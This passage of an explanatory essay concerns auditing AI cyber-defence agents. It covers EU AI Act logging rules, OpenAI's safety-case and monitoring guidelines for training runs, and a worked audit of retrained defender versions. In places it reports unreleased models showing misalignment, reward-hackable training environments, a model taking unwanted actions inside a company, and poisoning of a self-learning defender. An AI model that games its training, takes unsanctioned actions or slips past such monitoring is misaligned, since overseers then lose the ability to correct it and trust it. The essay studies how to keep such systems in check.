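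This arrangement works well for gradual changes but less well for self-play, because nobody can predict which tactics will emerge. Even if a provider promises to keep the action list the same, it can't promise that the defender will use it in the same way. The plan therefore has to limit measurable results, such as service interruptions, and it only works if somebody measures them for every version.

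Article 15(4) also requires developers of such systems to address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A defender can create one by isolating a healthy laptop. The laptop stops sending traffic, and the defender may wrongly learn from this that it stopped an attack.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically throughout their lifetime, under Article 12, and companies generally have to keep these logs for at least six months. A log shows what the defender did, but to find out what it would have done in slightly different circumstances, an investigator also needs the exact version that was running. Six months may be too short if an intruder goes unnoticed for longer.

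Many defenders fall outside these rules too. Article 2(3) exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Safety components of critical infrastructure count as high-risk, but Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A power company's network defender would therefore probably not be high-risk, although software that controls the power supply might be. Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

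### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

A dangerous agent can do harm before anyone deploys it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The safety documentation that OpenAI called for in September 2026 would therefore be needed before a training run continues. Ideally it would be a safety case of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are harder to make rigorous for AI, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

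On the day Chinese media reported the guidelines, they also reported that OpenAI had paused training of its newest models. OpenAI had already paused some of its work in August, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese financial journalist 卜 writes that the training team has to document how it prevents misaligned behaviour, contains the model and monitors the run. For example, software agents should look for flawed training environments that would reward hacking, and the company should keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do in training, testing and internal use. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

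Another team member then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist, and a head or vice president of research, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. An approval can lapse even if the model hasn't changed, so there should be a plan to pause every affected run at once if somebody later discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

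凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that it can remove the effects. Developers of a network defender would need the same ability, because a bad version may already have trained the attackers and defenders that followed it.

Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and senior research leaders are also responsible for the runs they review. The guidelines partly address this by making safety part of those leaders' performance reviews and giving internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the safety case. But outside access is already in dispute. OpenAI invited Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, to examine its training for four months. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of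 research has since complained that OpenAI limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who helped to develop these practices, make a related complaint in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They argue that safety staff need to work closely with outside experts without fear of dismissal. OpenAI had just fired all three, and Jasmine Wang had co-led its safety-case programme. The company told reporters that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the firings weren't about safety concerns. Whoever is right, a reviewer's veto does little good if all the evidence comes from a training team.

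### An audit for each version

The methods from the earlier cases can be combined into an audit of a defender that retrains every few weeks. The auditors should not be the people who train it, and they would do the following for each new version:

1. Save a signed snapshot of the version.
2. Obtain a record of how the team trained it, including every opponent it faced.
3. Replay a fixed set of known attacks and ordinary working days.
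4. Train new attackers against the frozen version.
5. Compare its behaviour with that of the last approved version.
6. Send it for a full review if it has changed by more than a stated limit.
7. Keep the last approved version ready to take over again.

To sign a snapshot, a program condenses the defender's files into a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single parameter. The auditor signs the hash with a secret key, and the network runs a defender only if it has a valid signature. The files should include the action mask, the shield and all the settings, since altering any of these can change what the defender does. A valid signature proves that the defender is the version the auditor examined, but not that it is safe.

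A defender that runs on another company's hosted language model may be impossible to save in this way, because the operator doesn't have the parameters and the host can change or withdraw the model. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that a US export-control order effectively disabled two Anthropic models for all customers in 2026. An operator who relied on one of them would have had no saved version to restore.

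For the replay, the auditors should store the attackers' policies, not just their recorded actions. A recorded attack might fail only because it targets a computer that the new defender has already isolated, whereas a stored policy can respond to what the defender does. Each attack also needs its own pass mark, because an average can hide a failure. With a 5% false-alarm rate per attack, the defender will appear to do worse against about five of every 100 attacks even when nothing has changed, so the auditors should rerun those attacks with new random seeds.

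Before redeploying a model that had taken unwanted actions inside the company, OpenAI replayed a small set of these cases with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It also turned observed failures into adversarial tests, and found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. These results are encouraging, but the cases were already known, and a training team that sees the same tests repeatedly may fit the defender to them. Step 4 therefore uses new attackers, which are adversarial policies like those that beat KataGo.

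The comparison in step 5 can use the distances from the hide-and-seek case, or count how often the two versions prefer different actions in the same recorded situations. The situations should come from both versions' games, since the new version may reach some that the old one never did. The auditors should also measure the distance from the version that reviewers originally examined, because changes can accumulate even when each update is limited. If every update can change the preferred action in 2% of situations, after 25 updates the defender could differ from that original version in as many as half of them.

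### One update from start to finish

Suppose version 7 of a defender is in service when the security team discovers attack D, which disrupts the main server in 60% of test episodes. The team retrains the defender against D and submits version 8. The auditors require that no known attack succeeds in more than 10% of episodes, and that none does more than three percentage points better than it did against version 7. They run 1,000 episodes of each attack:

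| Attack | Success against version 7 | Success against version 8 | Success against version 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| B | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| C | 2% | 35% | 4% |
| D | 60% | 6% | 8% |
| Average | 17% | 11% | 4% |

Version 8 has a better average than version 7, but attack C works again, although the team had fixed that weakness long ago. The training record shows that the team dropped C from the pool of opponents because version 7 was beating it so reliably. Training against D then taught version 8 to react to faint signs of an intrusion, and C works by producing many such signs on computers that don't matter.

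The auditors reject version 8, but version 7 is still in service and still loses to D most of the time. If attackers used only C and D, version 8 would suffer fewer disruptions unless C was at least 1.6 times as common as D. The team could do better than either version for now by choosing between them at random at the start of each episode. If it uses version 7 with probability p, C succeeds in

35 − 33p

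per cent of episodes and D in

6 + 54p

per cent. These are equal when p is one third, and both attacks then succeed 24% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which version is running can't do better with any of the four attacks. This is only a stopgap, because an intruder who can identify the version, or try repeatedly, will still get in.

The team puts C back into the pool and trains version 9, which passes the replay. The auditors then train five new attackers against it, and the best one succeeds in 22% of episodes. When version 7 was approved, the best of five attackers trained with the same compute succeeded in 25%. So version 9 seems no easier to attack than version 7 was, but it isn't secure. If the auditors demanded that every new attacker fail, they might never approve anything. They add the 22% attack to the test set, and the security team writes a temporary rule that blocks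 the connection it uses.

Next, the auditors show both versions 10,000 recorded situations. The preferred action differs in 300 of them, or 3%, within the 5% limit. But 240 of the 300 involve the same backup server, which version 7 would inspect and version 9 would isolate. In the replay of an ordinary night, isolating the server interrupts the company's backups, so the team adds an action mask that forbids it. Because the mask changes the policy, the auditors run the tests again before they sign.

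Version 9 spends its first week proposing actions while version 7 stays in control. This shows how often their choices differ on the real network, but not how an intruder would respond to version 9's choices. Version 9 then takes over one part of the network at a time. If service interruptions double, control automatically returns to version 7.

Attack D still beats version 7 in 60% of episodes, so the team needs a separate defence against D before it can safely roll back to that version. Restoring the old policy also doesn't reconnect the computers that version 9 isolated or recover the files it deleted. The team should practise the whole rollback procedure in advance.

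### Freezing the defender or letting it learn

Version 9 is frozen between updates, but a defender could instead keep learning from every incident. Lohn and colleagues list adaptability as a requirement for autonomous cyber defence, and quote a NATO research group's view that defenders must be able to learn by themselves because enemy malware constantly evolves. Attackers can also practise against a frozen defender, since it stays the same between updates.

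Attackers are improving quickly. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network intrusion. It struggled at the time against a hardened network with active defenders. A defender that had gone a year without updates would be at a serious disadvantage against such models.

A defender that changes after every incident never stays the same long enough to audit. Copies on different ships would also learn different things, so testing one would reveal less and less about the others. An intruder could even produce harmless traffic of a certain kind for weeks, until the defender learned to ignore it, and then hide an attack in that traffic. This can happen with periodic retraining too, but auditors can then compare the new version with the old one before it goes into service, and use the training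 record to identify which data to remove.

Whether an audit is worth the delay depends on how much each day costs. Suppose a bad update costs 50 times as much as one day without the fix. If one update in ten is bad, and an audit reduces that to one in 100, the audit saves

(0.10 − 0.01) × 50 = 4.5

days' worth of losses on average. It is therefore worth doing if it takes less than four and a half days. If attackers start to use the weakness widely and each day becomes ten times as expensive, the limit falls to about 11 hours.

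In such an emergency, the auditors could run the replay first and train new attackers after the update is in service. The replay alone would have caught the fault in version 8. The company could also block the attack with a handwritten rule while the audit continues. For most networks, freezing the defender in service and retraining a copy elsewhere seems better than letting it learn unsupervised, if the updates come often enough.

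The case for allowing some learning on board is stronger for a ship that is out of contact for months, because it can't receive updates. Developers could freeze the defender's neural network but let it adjust one number, such as how confident it must be before it isolates a computer. If this number can only move between 70% and 95%, auditors can test the defender at several points in that range before the ship leaves. The defender could then require more confidence after a series of false alarms, but it couldn't learn a tactic against a new kind of attack.
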